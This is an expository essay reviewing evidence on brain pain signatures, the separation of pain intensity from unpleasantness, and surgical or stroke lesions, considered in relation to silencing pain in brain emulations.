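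What a signature detects also depends on how researchers measured pain when they built it. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* reports that earlier signatures could not predict how much people grimaced at painful heat. The researchers had to fit a new signature to the facial expressions, and it overlapped little, if at all, with the others. Most signatures are trained to predict pain ratings, which an emulated rat cannot give. Researchers would have to train a signature on the rat's behaviour instead, and it might well detect flinching.

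### Chronic pain

Most of these signatures come from healthy people who felt brief pain in a laboratory. To get closer to chronic pain, researchers put capsaicin, which burns for minutes, on volunteers' tongues and built the Tonic Pain Signature. It is based on how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together, not on how active each region is.

The review *Brain Imaging Biomarkers for Chronic Pain* calls the signature's results in patients mixed. In people who had recently developed back pain, the signature predicted pain severity from scans taken while they continuously rated their pain, but not from resting scans. In people with long-standing back pain, the reverse was true. The signature also distinguished patients from healthy people in two other sets of scans, with 73 and 71 per cent accuracy.

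Later tests have not been much more encouraging. *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* found that the Neurologic Pain Signature and the Stimulus Intensity Independent Pain Signature both predicted how sensitive people were to pain, but seemed less accurate in older people and in patients with chronic pain. *Biological markers and psychosocial factors predict chronic pain conditions* used brain connections to identify people with fibromyalgia, chronic fatigue syndrome or widespread pain. A randomly chosen patient scored higher than a randomly chosen person without the condition only 64 to 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

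López-Solà, Pujol and colleagues (2022) reported one exception in *The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo*. They found that the signature responded when people with knee osteoarthritis took an anti-inflammatory drug. Osteoarthritis damages the joint, so these patients' pain probably depends more on signals from the body than fibromyalgia pain does, which may be why a signature trained on heat pain works better for them.

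Chronic pain may also look different in each brain. In *Personalized brain decoding of spontaneous pain in individuals with chronic pain* (2026), Lee, Jo and colleagues repeatedly scanned people with fibromyalgia for more than half a year. One volunteer completed 23 sessions and another 28. Each session included three ten-minute scans, during which the volunteers continuously rated their pain as it fluctuated without any stimulus. The researchers fitted a separate formula to each person's brain connections and tested it on sessions left out of the fitting.

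Over one-minute periods, the correlation between predicted and reported pain was 0.40 in the first person and 0.51 in the second. When the researchers averaged over whole sessions, it rose to 0.61 and 0.65. Neither person's formula worked at all for the other. The formulas relied on different regions. In one person these included the hippocampus and the tip of the temporal lobe, which are important for memory, and in the other they included areas for movement and touch. The Tonic Pain Signature did not work for either person.

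This worked in only two people. Decoding failed for a third volunteer, who completed just 12 sessions. The first 12 sessions were also too few for the other two, though 12 sessions picked at random from the whole half-year often did better, probably because they covered more of the variety in the person's pain. Decoding from electrodes inside the brain has had similar success. In *Decoding Chronic Pain States from Distributed Intracranial Recordings*, Saal, Khambhati and colleagues (2026) could tell high from low pain in five of six patients.

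An emulation could provide far more data than Lee and colleagues had, since an emulated person could do thousands of sessions and the software could record every neuron. But recording every neuron would make the fitting harder, because the formula would need a weight for each of billions of neurons and the number of pain ratings would still be limited. Collecting those ratings would also require the emulated person to be in pain.

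### False alarms

Most of a pain test's positive results can be wrong even when its overall accuracy is high. Courts have already had to consider such tests as evidence. Davis (2016), in *Legal and ethical issues of using brain imaging to diagnose pain*, describes the case of Carl Koch, who burned his arm at work and sued his employer over the lasting pain. A neuroscientist scanned his brain while stimulating each arm and reported that the responses differed. The judge admitted the scan as evidence, and the employer settled for much more than it had first offered. Davis objects that the test had no control for salience and did not compare Koch with healthy people, so nobody knew how often it would give the same result in someone without pain.

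Even with known error rates, the result depends on how common pain is. Suppose a monitor checks an emulated brain 10,000 times, and the emulated person is in pain on 1 per cent of those occasions. Let the monitor have a sensitivity and a specificity of 94 per cent, which is about what Wager and colleagues found in their first group. It detects 94 of the 100 painful moments. It also raises the alarm in 6 per cent of the 9,900 painless ones, which is 594 times. So 94 of its 688 alarms are right, or about 14 per cent. This is the same use of Bayes' theorem as in the test of a single region:

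P(pain | alarm) = (0.94 × 0.01) / (0.94 × 0.01 + 0.06 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14.

With the 76 and 77 per cent that Petre and colleagues found against harder alternatives, only about 3 per cent of positive results would be correct. For half of them to be correct at a sensitivity of 94 per cent, the specificity would have to be just over 99 per cent.

Requiring alarms on two readings in a row would help if the errors were independent, and about 71 per cent of the double alarms would then be right. But many of the errors would not be independent. For example, if intense warmth raises the score, an emulated person in a hot bath will set off the alarm on every reading.

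In this example the monitor misses only six painful moments, fewer than one in a thousand of the times it gives no alarm. Davis considers missed pain the most worrying error in patients, because it could lead a doctor or an insurer to deny them treatment. It would also be the worst error in an emulation. The 94 per cent would offer little reassurance if the signature did not respond at all to a certain kind of pain, because someone could then have that pain all day without triggering an alarm.

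A monitor of this kind would probably not reach 94 per cent. Wager and colleagues averaged several trials in each condition and knew when each trial started. A monitor that had to judge each moment by itself would have noisier data.

### Weights and causes

The largest weights in a signature do not show where pain comes from or which places to silence. Petre and colleagues point out that machine learning is designed to make good predictions, not to recover the processes that generated the data.

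A region that helps to produce pain can have a weight of zero. If two regions always have the same activity, the fitting procedure may give weight to only one, because the other adds no information. So although the whole-brain formula did no better than one restricted to 30 per cent of the brain, the rest of the brain may still play a part in pain.

Different weights can also predict pain about equally well. The indicator of pain sensitivity in *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator* had weights almost uncorrelated with those of the two older signatures, although all three predicted people's sensitivity in new data. Some difference is unsurprising, because the indicator was meant to compare people with each other, while the older signatures were meant to follow changes within one person. But an emulator who silenced the most heavily weighted places would silence different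 places depending on which of the three they used.

A region can even have a large weight when its activity is unrelated to pain. Suppose activity in region A equals a person's pain plus their alertness, and activity in region B equals alertness alone. The best formula for pain is then A − B, which gives B as much weight as A. If the person's pain is 5 and their alertness is 2, A is 7, B is 2 and the score is 5. Now suppose a program adjusts the emulation to bring the score down to 0 by raising B to 7. A monitor using this score would show no pain, but the person's pain would still be 5.

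## Pain intensity, pain unpleasantness and the case for silencing only the second

An emulator may not need to remove pain altogether. Someone who loves very hot curry can rate the burning as strong and not mind it, while a dull toothache can make a whole night miserable. Researchers therefore ask people separately about pain intensity, which is how strong the pain feels, and pain unpleasantness, which is how much it bothers them. If only the unpleasantness is bad for the person in pain, an emulator could silence whatever produces it and leave the sensation alone. An emulated woman would still know that her hand was burning and how strongly, but she wouldn't suffer.

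What she felt would no longer be pain by the IASP's definition, which requires an unpleasant experience. Silencing only the source of unpleasantness might also disturb less of the model than silencing the whole pain matrix. But this is possible only if the brain produces unpleasantness and intensity at least partly in different ways, and people's ability to rate the two separately doesn't show that it does.

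### Changing unpleasantness by hypnosis

Rainville, Carrier and colleagues (1999) in Montreal used hypnosis to try to change how intense people rated a pain without changing how unpleasant they rated it, and vice versa. In the three experiments reported in *Dissociation of sensory and affective dimensions of pain using hypnotic modulation*, volunteers held a hand in painfully hot water for a minute and rated both. Suggestions about how much the heat bothered them changed the unpleasantness ratings but had little effect on the intensity ratings. Suggestions about how strong the heat felt changed both ratings.

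The researchers also scanned eight of the volunteers with positron emission tomography (PET), which uses a radioactive tracer to measure blood flow in the brain. According to *Neural Bases of Hypnosis*, they picked people who were highly susceptible to hypnosis and whose unpleasantness ratings had changed the most while their intensity ratings had changed the least. During each scan, the volunteer's left hand was in water at either a neutral 35 °C or a painful 47 °C (temperatures from *Cerebral mechanisms of hypnotic induction and suggestion*, 1999). The volunteers were scanned first without hypnosis, then under hypnosis alone, and finally under hypnosis after suggestions that the heat would bother them either more or less.

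*Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997) reports that pain raised blood flow in the anterior cingulate cortex more after the suggestions for high unpleasantness than after those for low unpleasantness. Blood flow there also correlated with the unpleasantness ratings. The primary somatosensory cortex responded about equally in both conditions.

Choosing people who could change one rating without the other was a sensible way to study what happens in the brain when someone does, but it means the experiment cannot be used to estimate how many people can. Hypnotised people may also give whatever ratings they think the hypnotist wants. Rainville and colleagues have some evidence against this, since in one of the earlier experiments people's heart rates rose more when they rated the heat as more unpleasant, but showed no such link with intensity.

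A companion study, *Cortical representation of the sensory dimension of pain* (2001), used suggestions about intensity instead. Hofbauer, who ran it, gives the details in his thesis, *Neural mechanisms underlying pain perception and its alteration by conscious state* (2002). From a group of 22 people, he chose ten who could reliably change the sensation, and scanned each of them twelve times, for a minute each time. He set the painful temperature for each person, between 46 and 47.5 °C, so that they rated its intensity between 40 and 80 out of 100. This time the suggestions changed the response of the primary somatosensory cortex. The researchers called the two studies a double dissociation, meaning that each kind of suggestion altered a region that the other did not.

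### Why the separation is only partial

The ratings in these experiments fit a simple model in which the brain first works out how strong a pain is and then how much it matters. Let I be intensity, U unpleasantness, and a the amount by which a pain of a given strength bothers the person. Then

U = a × I.

Suppose a pain has an intensity of 60 and a is 1, so its unpleasantness is also 60. A suggestion that halves a lowers unpleasantness to 30 and leaves intensity at 60, while one that lowers intensity to 40 also lowers unpleasantness to 40. To remove only the unpleasantness, an emulator would have to set a to zero.

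Under the model, if activity in the anterior cingulate cortex follows U, it should have changed in both studies, because unpleasantness changed in both. But in the second study, Rainville (1998) found only a small effect there, which was not statistically significant (*Brain Imaging Studies of the Hypnotic Modulation of Pain Sensation*). The study had ten participants, which may have been too few to detect a change. Or the cingulate response in the first study may have come partly from something else that the suggestions changed, such as attention or emotion. Either way, it is doubtful that the dissociation is a double one, and Rainville himself wrote of a "partial segregation" of the regions involved.

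The scans compared pain that people minded more with pain that they minded less, and neither study was designed to remove unpleasantness altogether. The scans also could not show whether the cingulate activity caused the unpleasantness or resulted from it.

### People who feel pain and do not mind it

In the 1920s the Viennese doctors Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described pain asymbolia, a condition in which some people with brain damage, usually from a stroke, say that a pinprick hurts but seem not to care. In 1988 the neurologist Marcelo Berthier and two colleagues reported on six such patients. They could tell sharp from dull and recognised pain as pain, but did not pull away properly or show distress, and some smiled or laughed during the tests. All six had damage to the insula, which is not the region identified in Rainville's hypnosis study.

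In *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, the philosopher Nikola Grahek argued that people with pain asymbolia feel pain without being in pain. On his account, pain has separable parts, and asymbolia removes the part that makes it unpleasant. Patients still feel the sensation, but it no longer feels threatening or moves them to act. If he is right, asymbolia is a natural example of the change someone would want to make in a brain emulation.

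Colin Klein, another philosopher, disagreed in *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* (2015). He thinks a pain is something like a command to protect a part of the body, and that such a command motivates only people who care about their bodies. He argues that asymbolic patients have lost this care, so their pains may be ordinary.

The main evidence for Klein's view is that Berthier's patients also failed to react normally to threatening gestures and spoken threats. If asymbolia removed only the unpleasantness of pain, a raised fist should still have alarmed them. Grahek knew this and thought the patients had lost their appreciation of threats in general, so he and Klein agree on most of the facts. They disagree about whether to describe the loss as a change in the pain or in the person.

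Klein's account gives no reason to expect a circuit for the unpleasantness of pain alone. An emulated person with the same damage as the patients would not mind being burned, but might also fail to avoid an oncoming car.

The evidence is too limited to settle the dispute. Doctors have described few cases, mostly through short bedside tests, and a stroke rarely damages only one system. Schilder and Stengel's patient also had trouble with language, which makes it harder to know what she meant when she said something hurt. An asymbolic patient might use the word "pain" for a sharp sensation that has no painful quality, much as people call a colour warm.

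### Silencing part of the amygdala in mice

Mice cannot describe what they feel, but experimenters can temporarily switch off chosen neurons in a mouse. *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain* (Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that did this in the basolateral amygdala, which helps to mark events as good or bad.

The researchers first fixed tiny microscopes to the heads of mice and watched the neurons there light up as they pricked the animals' paws or put drops of very hot or cold water on them. About 24 per cent of the active neurons responded to at least one of these stimuli. Many of them also responded to other unpleasant stimuli, such as a bitter taste, a loud noise or a puff of air in the face. But about 6 per cent of all the neurons responded only to the painful stimuli, and fMRI would have great difficulty detecting such pain-specific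 activity.

To silence the neurons, the researchers used mice with a genetic modification that let them label whichever cells were active at a particular time. They pricked the mice's paws, and the amygdala neurons that responded began to make an artificial receptor. The drug clozapine-N-oxide then inhibited only the neurons carrying that receptor. It had no effect on the pain behaviour of mice without the receptor.

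After the drug, mice still jerked their paws away from pinpricks, heat and cold, but they spent less time attending to the paw and made fewer attempts to escape. In another test, mice could walk along a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other. Mice given salt water soon learned to avoid both ends, while mice given the drug went there more often and stayed longer. The drugged mice were no bolder than usual in a maze that frightens mice, so the drug had not simply made them less anxious.

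Corder and colleagues then tested mice with an injured sciatic nerve, which makes even a light touch seem to hurt. After the injury, light touch activated many more of the amygdala neurons that responded to pain. Six weeks after the injury, silencing the neurons that responded to light touch greatly reduced the mice's attempts to protect themselves, though they withdrew their paws just as quickly. When these mice could choose between a chamber at a comfortable temperature and one that got steadily colder, they showed little preference. Uninjured mice avoided the cold, so the treated mice appear to have lost some of their normal caution along with the extra sensitivity from the injury.

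The researchers concluded that these neurons are necessary for the unpleasantness of pain, but they do not think their activity could account for the whole experience. They suggest that the neurons attach a "pain tag" to an event and send the tag to other regions, which combine it with sensation and memory.

### Imitating morphine in the cingulate cortex

Patients who take morphine often say that the pain is still there but bothers them less. Oswell, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits*, tried to find out how morphine does this and to produce the same effect without the drug. They published the work first as a preprint and then in *Nature* in January 2026.

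Morphine acts on the mu-opioid receptor, a protein found on neurons in many parts of the nervous system. When the researchers deleted the receptor only from the anterior cingulate cortex of mice, a low dose of morphine no longer did much to reduce licking, guarding and escape. In mice that had no mu-opioid receptors at all, restoring the receptor only in the cingulate made the drug work again. So receptors in this one region were both necessary and sufficient for this part of morphine's effect, at least at this dose.

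The team also built a system that films mice from below and uses machine learning to sort their behaviour into six types, such as walking, grooming and licking a particular paw. A statistical model then identified six underlying states from how the mice switched between these behaviours. The researchers combined the time spent in each state into a score, which rose after an injury and fell with morphine, and used it as a measure of how much pain bothered the mouse. In the cingulate, about a third of the recorded neurons became either more or less active when a mouse started to lick its injured paw. Morphine reduced the activity of both groups, though in different ways.

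They then designed a virus that carries the gene for an inhibitory receptor and a stretch of DNA that switches the gene on mainly in cells that make the mu-opioid receptor. Once they had injected it into the cingulate, they could silence these cells with a drug. Three weeks after a nerve injury, 30 mice with the inhibitory receptor and 19 without it received the drug daily for a week. In the mice with the receptor, spontaneous licking and the pain score fell after one dose and were still low after a week, so the mice had not become tolerant. These mice also reacted less to hot water and to a cooling liquid, but their paws withdrew from pressure at the same threshold as before.

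Silencing these cells also reduced activity in other regions. When the researchers lightly touched the injured paw, 14 of the 19 downstream regions they examined had fewer active neurons than in control mice. One small set of cells can evidently influence a large part of the network that responds to a painful touch, so distributed activity does not by itself imply that an emulator would have to edit the whole brain. But it also means that the effects of such an edit can spread well beyond the silenced cells.

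Published results show only that the treatment reduces pain in mice, although Penn Medicine's *Gene therapy ‘switch’ may offer non-addictive pain relief* (2026) describes it as an "off switch" for pain felt in the brain. Some of the researchers have applied for a patent on the DNA sequences involved.

### What the mice may have been feeling

Oswell and colleagues write that an animal's pain "is not directly observable". A mouse with an injured paw may be in pain without licking it. Their score partly addresses this by using many behaviours over many seconds, but they chose it because injury raised it and morphine lowered it. The score would therefore also fall if morphine made mice less inclined to act on an unpleasantness they still felt.

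There is a serious possibility that the mice still hurt but stopped licking, because the anterior cingulate cortex also helps to choose actions and keep an animal working at a task. Oswell and colleagues suggest that licking relieves pain, so a mouse that still hurt but no longer licked would be worse off than before.

The preserved reflexes are also weak evidence. Withdrawal can be a purely spinal reflex, so a mouse could still withdraw even if it felt the stimulus only faintly or not at all. Both teams nevertheless take the reflexes as a sign that the mice could still feel and detect the stimulus normally. The experiments cannot distinguish a mouse that feels strong pain but does not mind it from one that feels weaker pain. In people, researchers separate intensity from unpleasantness by asking about each.

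One of Oswell's experiments let mice choose whether to have certain cingulate neurons silenced. The researchers put a light-sensitive protein into neurons that responded to painful heat, so that light would silence them. The light came on whenever a mouse entered one of two chambers. Over seven daily sessions, mice with a nerve injury increasingly chose that chamber, and they still preferred it on a final test day. Loss of motivation alone would not explain why they sought out the silencing. Uninjured mice showed no preference, which suggests that the silencing was not pleasant in itself. The most likely explanation is that it gave the injured mice relief. The experiment does not show how much relief they got, or whether the pain became weaker or only less unpleasant.

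Another difficulty is that researchers have found candidate sources of unpleasantness in several parts of the brain. *Distinct parafascicular neuronal ensembles mediate the sensory and affective dimensions* reports two separate groups of neurons in a part of the mouse thalamus, one for nociception and one for the anxiety that accompanies facial nerve pain. The second group forms a loop with the parabrachial complex that sustains the anxiety. This affective side of pain differs somewhat from the one Corder and colleagues studied, since silencing the amygdala neurons left anxiety unchanged. Silencing only the amygdala neurons in an emulated mouse might therefore leave it anxious about a pain that it no longer tried to escape.

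### Livestock that would not suffer

The philosopher Adam Shriver made a similar proposal for living animals in *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (2009). He argued that decades of moral argument had not reduced the suffering on factory farms, and that genetic engineering might. Farm animals could be bred with little or no capacity to find pain unpleasant, while keeping the reflexes and sensations that protect them from injury. He pointed to mice without two enzymes active in the anterior cingulate cortex. These mice responded normally to brief painful stimuli, but did not develop the usual lasting sensitivity after an injury. He argued that if factory farming is going to continue, everyone who cares about animal welfare should prefer that it use such animals.

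The enzyme experiments do not show that pain can lose its unpleasantness without becoming less intense. A mouse that reacts normally to a brief burn may well find the burn unpleasant, and less sensitivity after an injury could mean less intense pain. Later work has not shown this separation either. A pig usually lives for about six months before slaughter, but Oswell's longest treatment lasted one week, and the silencing in Corder's experiments lasted as long as a dose of the drug. No experiment has shown that an animal or a person can permanently lose all the unpleasantness of pain and keep the sensation.

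The nearest human case may be Henry Molaison, long known as H.M. Surgeons treating his epilepsy removed parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the amygdala. In tests long afterwards, he did not find even the strongest heat painful, although other people did. *Amygdala Plasticity and Pain* treats this as a loss of pain perception, while Corder and colleagues cite the same tests as an example of sensation without unpleasantness. The operation also left him unable to form lasting new memories of his life. Damage to the amygdala does not always have this effect on pain. The patient with extensive damage on both sides of the brain had also lost much of the amygdala but still found pain distressing.

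Shriver's plan would face moral objections even if it succeeded completely. A hen that did not mind a broken wing could still be frightened, bored or unable to do what hens want to do in a crowded shed. The philosopher Paul Thompson had already discussed a strain of blind chickens that seem less troubled by crowding than chickens that can see. Many people think choosing to farm them for that reason would be wrong, even if they suffer less, though it is hard to say who is wronged when those particular chickens would otherwise never have existed. Arianna Ferrari objected in 2012 that such schemes adapt animals to bad conditions and leave the exploitation in place.

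Shriver's argument can survive these objections, since an animal in a bad shed is still better off without pain that it minds. The argument has more trouble with the possibility that the altered animals would still suffer. Farmers who believed that their pigs could not suffer would have less reason to look for wounds or treat them. If the pigs had lost only the behaviour by which people recognise suffering, the change would have made their lives worse.

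## What happens to pain when parts of the brain are cut or destroyed

The longest treatment in the mouse experiments lasted a week, but the human evidence covers much longer periods. For more than a century, surgeons have destroyed parts of the nervous system to stop pain, and some of their patients lived for many years afterwards. Strokes and infections have destroyed some of the same parts in other people. *Entangled brains and the experience of pains* reports the view that none of the brain structures involved in pain seems either necessary or sufficient for it. The surgical record mostly supports the claim that none is necessary, but many patients did get relief, and for a few it lasted decades.

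### Cutting the spinothalamic tract

Early in the twentieth century the neurologist William Spiller saw a patient who felt no pain below a certain level of the body. Tuberculosis had damaged the front outer quarter of the spinal cord on both sides, where the spinothalamic tract runs. Spiller persuaded the neurosurgeon Edward Martin to cut the same part in someone with severe pain in both legs. Martin operated in January 1911. *History of Spinal Cord “Pain” Pathways Including the Pathways Not Taken* (Basbaum, 2022) quotes a report that the patient had "great relief" twelve days later. The operation became known as cordotomy. Surgeons cut the side opposite the pain because most of the tract's fibres cross over. Today they usually put a needle into the neck of a sedated but conscious patient and destroy the tract with a heated electrode.

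Pain ratings drop sharply soon after the operation. *Percutaneous cervical cordotomy for cancer-related pain* (Poolman, Makin and colleagues, 2020) reports on 159 British cancer patients who had it between 2012 and 2017. Their worst pain fell from an average of 9 out of 10 to 3, even though doctors typically halved their opioids at about the same time. In *The Impact of CT-Guided Cordotomy on Severe Cancer Pain*, which covers 21 patients, the median rating fell from 10 to 1. Neither study had a comparison group, but placebo effects in laboratory experiments are far smaller than these drops. Patients also lose the ability to feel pinpricks, heat and cold in the painful part of the body, so the operation removes sensation as well as distress.

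Pain relief from a cordotomy often fades. *Open Anterolateral Cordotomy for Cancer Pain* (Mazzucchi, Galieri and colleagues, 2026) cites figures in which 13 per cent of patients had unsatisfactory relief one to three months after the operation, and 53 per cent after six to eighteen months. *Systematic Review and Evidence-based Guideline on Neuroablative Procedures* (Raslan, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2021), a guideline from American neurosurgeons, advises doctors to expect at least six months of relief.

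Patients without cancer live long enough to show whether relief from the surgery lasts. Basbaum concludes that pain "almost always returns", citing a study in which only 20 per cent of such patients still had relief within a year, even though autopsies confirmed that the surgery had been successful. *Long-term efficacy of surgical cordotomy in intractable non-malignant pain*, by Jack and Lloyd, is more optimistic. About 40 per cent of its patients had prolonged relief that let them return to work and live normally, and Jack and Lloyd suspected that the decline levels off. *Four-decade maintenance of analgesia with percutaneous cordotomy* (2012) describes a patient who had complete relief for more than 35 years. Pain therefore doesn't always return, but a patient who has just had the operation can't count on lasting relief.

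We can learn very little about this from the cancer studies. Half of the patients in the British register died within 1.3 months of the operation, and the median follow-up was nine days. If their risk of dying stayed constant, only six or seven of the 159 would have been alive after six months, and probably none after a year. Survival was short partly because doctors usually reserve cordotomy for people who are likely to die within a year, since those who live longer can develop a new pain from the damage itself.

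New pain can also appear much sooner. In *New pain following cordotomy* (2001), 33 of 45 cancer patients developed new pain after a cordotomy on one side. In 28 of them, it was centred on the mirror image of the original site, for example in the right hip if the left had hurt before. The new pain was temporary in seven patients, weaker than the original pain in 25, and equally severe in one. It was more likely to appear in patients whose cordotomy had worked. Some of it was not caused by the operation, since scans of eight patients showed diseased tissue at the new site.

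*The human spinothalamic tract* (Allam, Larkin and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate of mirror pain after a one-sided cordotomy at 33 to 73 per cent. Mazzucchi and colleagues found it in only one of 33 patients who had open surgery, but seven of the eleven articles they reviewed describe just one or two people, and surgeons may be more likely to publish successes. More rarely, patients feel severe burning or other unpleasant sensations in the region the operation numbed. Basbaum warns that this can be worse than the original pain.

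### Lesions of the thalamus

Surgeons sometimes try to treat pain by destroying part of the thalamus. They have targeted both the nuclei that pass touch and other sensations to the somatosensory cortex and the medial nuclei, which are nearer the middle of the brain. They usually choose the medial nuclei, partly because they believe these deal with the emotional side of pain.

Raslan and colleagues found only two studies of cancer pain that met their criteria. In one, surgeons used focused radiation to destroy a medial nucleus in 52 patients. Eight had excellent relief, 20 satisfactory relief and 24 no substantial relief. In the other, surgeons used a heated electrode on either a medial or a sensory nucleus, and about nine in ten patients had relief with either target. But 53 per cent of those with medial lesions and 36 per cent of those with sensory lesions had temporary changes in consciousness,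 which might make their early pain ratings hard to interpret. The relief rates in the two studies could differ because of the technique, the patients or how the doctors defined relief.

A longer follow-up covers 55 people with chronic pain from nerve damage, according to a summary by the Focused Ultrasound Foundation, which promotes the use of ultrasound in surgery. Surgeons destroyed the central lateral nucleus of the thalamus, on both sides in most cases. After an average of four and a half years, more than half of the patients reported at least 50 per cent less pain, and the average reduction was 42 per cent. These results are encouraging, but they also show that people can lose this nucleus on both sides and still have pain.

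Accidental damage to the thalamus can cause pain rather than relieve it. In Dejerine–Roussy syndrome, a stroke damages the sensory nuclei where much of the spinothalamic tract ends, and the patient develops severe pain on the opposite side of the body. Even a light touch may hurt. If these nuclei only relayed pain signals to the cortex, destroying them should have made the patient less sensitive to pain.

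### Operations on the cortex

Surgeons removed somatosensory cortex in only a small number of people with chronic pain, and did not follow them up well enough to establish a reliable success rate. Melzack pointed out that the pain returned in amputees who had the operation. A stroke patient described by the neurologist Markus Ploner and his colleagues in 1999 is better evidence of what this cortex contributes. The man had lost the hand area of the primary somatosensory cortex and the secondary somatosensory cortex on the right side. When a laser heated his left hand strongly enough, he had a clearly unpleasant feeling that he wanted to avoid, but he could not say exactly where it was or what it was like. He seems to have kept the unpleasantness of pain but lost most of the sensation.

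In a cingulotomy, surgeons make small lesions in the anterior cingulate cortex and the cingulum beneath it, usually on both sides. The operation should reduce the unpleasantness of pain but not its intensity, which makes it the closest surgical equivalent of editing a brain emulation to remove only the unpleasantness. According to the review *The cingulum*, patients can often still feel the pain afterwards but say that it does not "worry them".

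The success rates of cingulotomy are hard to interpret. *Cingulotomy for Intractable Pain* cites an earlier review in which 149 of 224 patients (67 per cent) had significant relief after surgery. Only 156 were followed for at least three months, and 87 of those (56 per cent) had relief. If none of the other 68 benefited, the rate for all 224 patients would be 39 per cent.

*The cingulum* gives success rates for cingulotomy of 59 per cent in the first three months, 49 per cent at three to six months and 77 per cent after a year or more. The later rise does not show that cingulotomy works better with time. The early figure includes 53 people without cancer and the late one includes 118, so many of the late patients cannot have been in the early group. Patients who are doing well may also be more willing to come back for a check-up. In cancer patients the late rate is 82 per cent, but that is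 nine of eleven people.

A single "pain" rating also obscures how these patients improved, because it combines how strong the pain is with how much it bothers them. A man who feels the same ache but no longer minds it might rate it 8 for its strength or 3 for how little it bothers him.

The older prefrontal operations produced a more extreme version of the same change. From the 1930s to the 1950s, surgeons cut the connections between the frontal lobes and the rest of the brain, mostly to treat mental illness but sometimes for pain. After a lobotomy, many patients stopped complaining about their pain and asking for drugs, but when questioned, they said the pain was still there. Melzack and Wall noted that the same people might complain loudly about a pinprick. This suggests that they could still find pain unpleasant, but perhaps no longer worried about what a lasting pain meant or how long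 it would go on.

Lobotomy also left many people apathetic, impulsive or unable to plan their lives. Someone who has stopped caring about most things will probably complain less about pain too, so fewer complaints after the operation don't show that the frontal lobes have a special role in pain. Doctors rarely measured these patients' pain consistently, and there are no rates of pain relief that can be fairly compared with those for cordotomy.

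### Damage from strokes and infections

If the posterior insula and parietal operculum are the cortical source of pain, people who lose them should feel less of it. The evidence is mixed. In 2009 Christopher Starr and his colleagues tested two people with extensive damage to the insula, who rated painful heat as more intense than healthy people of a similar age did. The researchers suggested that the insula helps to adjust pain and that losing it had reduced that control. The two patients may also have been unusually sensitive to pain before their strokes.

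Herpes encephalitis, an infection of the brain, destroyed much of one patient's insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala on both sides, but he still felt pain. Justin Feinstein and his colleagues described his case in 2016. His words, his face, his voice, the way he pulled away and the automatic reactions of his body all indicated that he was in pain, and some of his reactions were stronger than normal. The regions he lost include most of those that researchers link with the unpleasantness of pain, so his case is strong evidence that a person can suffer without them.

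The case doesn't show that the damaged regions played no part in the patient's pain before his illness, because Feinstein and colleagues tested him decades later, when his brain had had plenty of time to adapt. It also provides little evidence about the parietal operculum. But it's much harder to explain away than a case of damage on one side, where the other hemisphere might be producing the pain.

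Strokes in the operculum and insula can impair the ability to feel pain and also cause chronic pain. Luis Garcia-Larrea and his colleagues in Lyon searched the records of 270 patients with abnormal bodily sensations and found five who could no longer feel pain and temperature normally on one side of the body but had chronic pain on that side. Their senses of touch and limb position were normal. All five had damage to the posterior insula and the inner part of the parietal operculum.

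Damage to the area impaired the sense of pain and temperature but left other bodily sensations intact, which supports the claim that the area has a special role in pain. It also suggests that removing the area may not end pain, because the patients had become worse at feeling a burn but had pain with no burn to cause it. Five patients out of 270 are too few to estimate how often such a stroke causes chronic pain, and the sample may leave out people who only feel less pain after a stroke, since they may never see a specialist.

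### Why pain returns

Sometimes the surgeon performing a cordotomy misses part of the target. Allam and colleagues describe people whose spinothalamic fibres do not cross to the other side, or run further back in the cord than usual. In the chest region, fibres may cross anywhere from one to six segments above where they enter. Mazzucchi and colleagues mention two patients whose first cordotomy was too small and who had good relief after a second. This can explain why some operations fail, but not why pain returns months after a complete cut.

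One explanation is that signals take other routes. Some neurons deep in the grey matter of the spinal cord receive signals from both sides of the body and send fibres up both sides, so a cut on one side leaves part of this pathway intact. Signals can also travel up the cord through chains of short neurons. Basbaum tested this in rats for his doctoral thesis by cutting halfway through the cord on the left and, several segments lower, halfway through on the right. Together, the cuts should have interrupted every long fibre running straight up from the hind legs. The rats could not respond with their limbs, but they still moved their heads to stop a painful stimulus to a hind paw. This is better evidence of pain than a reflex, because the rats had to use their brains to control a part of the body above the cuts.

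In a person, such an alternative route might carry few signals before a cordotomy and more afterward. If so, the spinothalamic tract may be necessary for a cancer patient's pain in the first week after the operation but not a year later. The result of a test for necessity would then depend on its timing, and researchers who tested only in the first month would overestimate the tract's role.

The second explanation is that neurons in the spinal cord become more sensitive after an injury, so they may respond strongly to signals that used to have little effect. Allam and colleagues cite a study that measured temporal summation, the tendency for repeated identical stimuli to hurt more and more, in patients before surgery. Patients with higher values were more likely to develop mirror pain later. This suggests that some patients' nervous systems were already prone to new pain, and that the cordotomy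 triggered or revealed it.

Third, a lesion can remove inhibition by destroying neurons that keep others quiet or by cutting off the signals that drive them. The physiologist Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard found the best evidence for this in the nineteenth century. He had shown that cutting halfway through an animal's spinal cord removes pain on the opposite side of the body below the cut, which became one of the main reasons for believing in a crossed pain pathway. But he later found that the pain could return after a second half-cut lower down, or after he slightly stretched the sciatic nerve on the numb side.

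A second cut cannot repair a severed pathway, so if pain came back, the signals must still have had a way to reach the brain after the first cut, and something must have been suppressing them. In 1894, Brown-Séquard rejected his own theory of a crossed pain pathway and argued that such cuts change how strongly the nervous system excites or inhibits itself. Few neurologists took notice, and Martin performed the first cordotomy in 1911. The neurologist Derek Denny-Brown made the second cut above the first and also found that the numbness disappeared. He thought this cut had interrupted brainstem signals that normally inhibit the dorsal horn.

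A similar idea may explain pain after a stroke in the thalamus. Craig (1998), in *A New Version of the Thalamic Disinhibition Hypothesis of Central Pain*, proposes that signals about cold normally inhibit burning pain, and that the stroke removes those signals. He bases this on the thermal grill, a set of alternating warm and cool bars that can produce a burning pain when touched together, though neither temperature hurts by itself. Craig thinks the warm bars reduce the activity of neurons that signal cold, so those neurons inhibit the burning pain less. If he is right, the stroke patient's pain comes from surviving neurons that have lost this inhibition.

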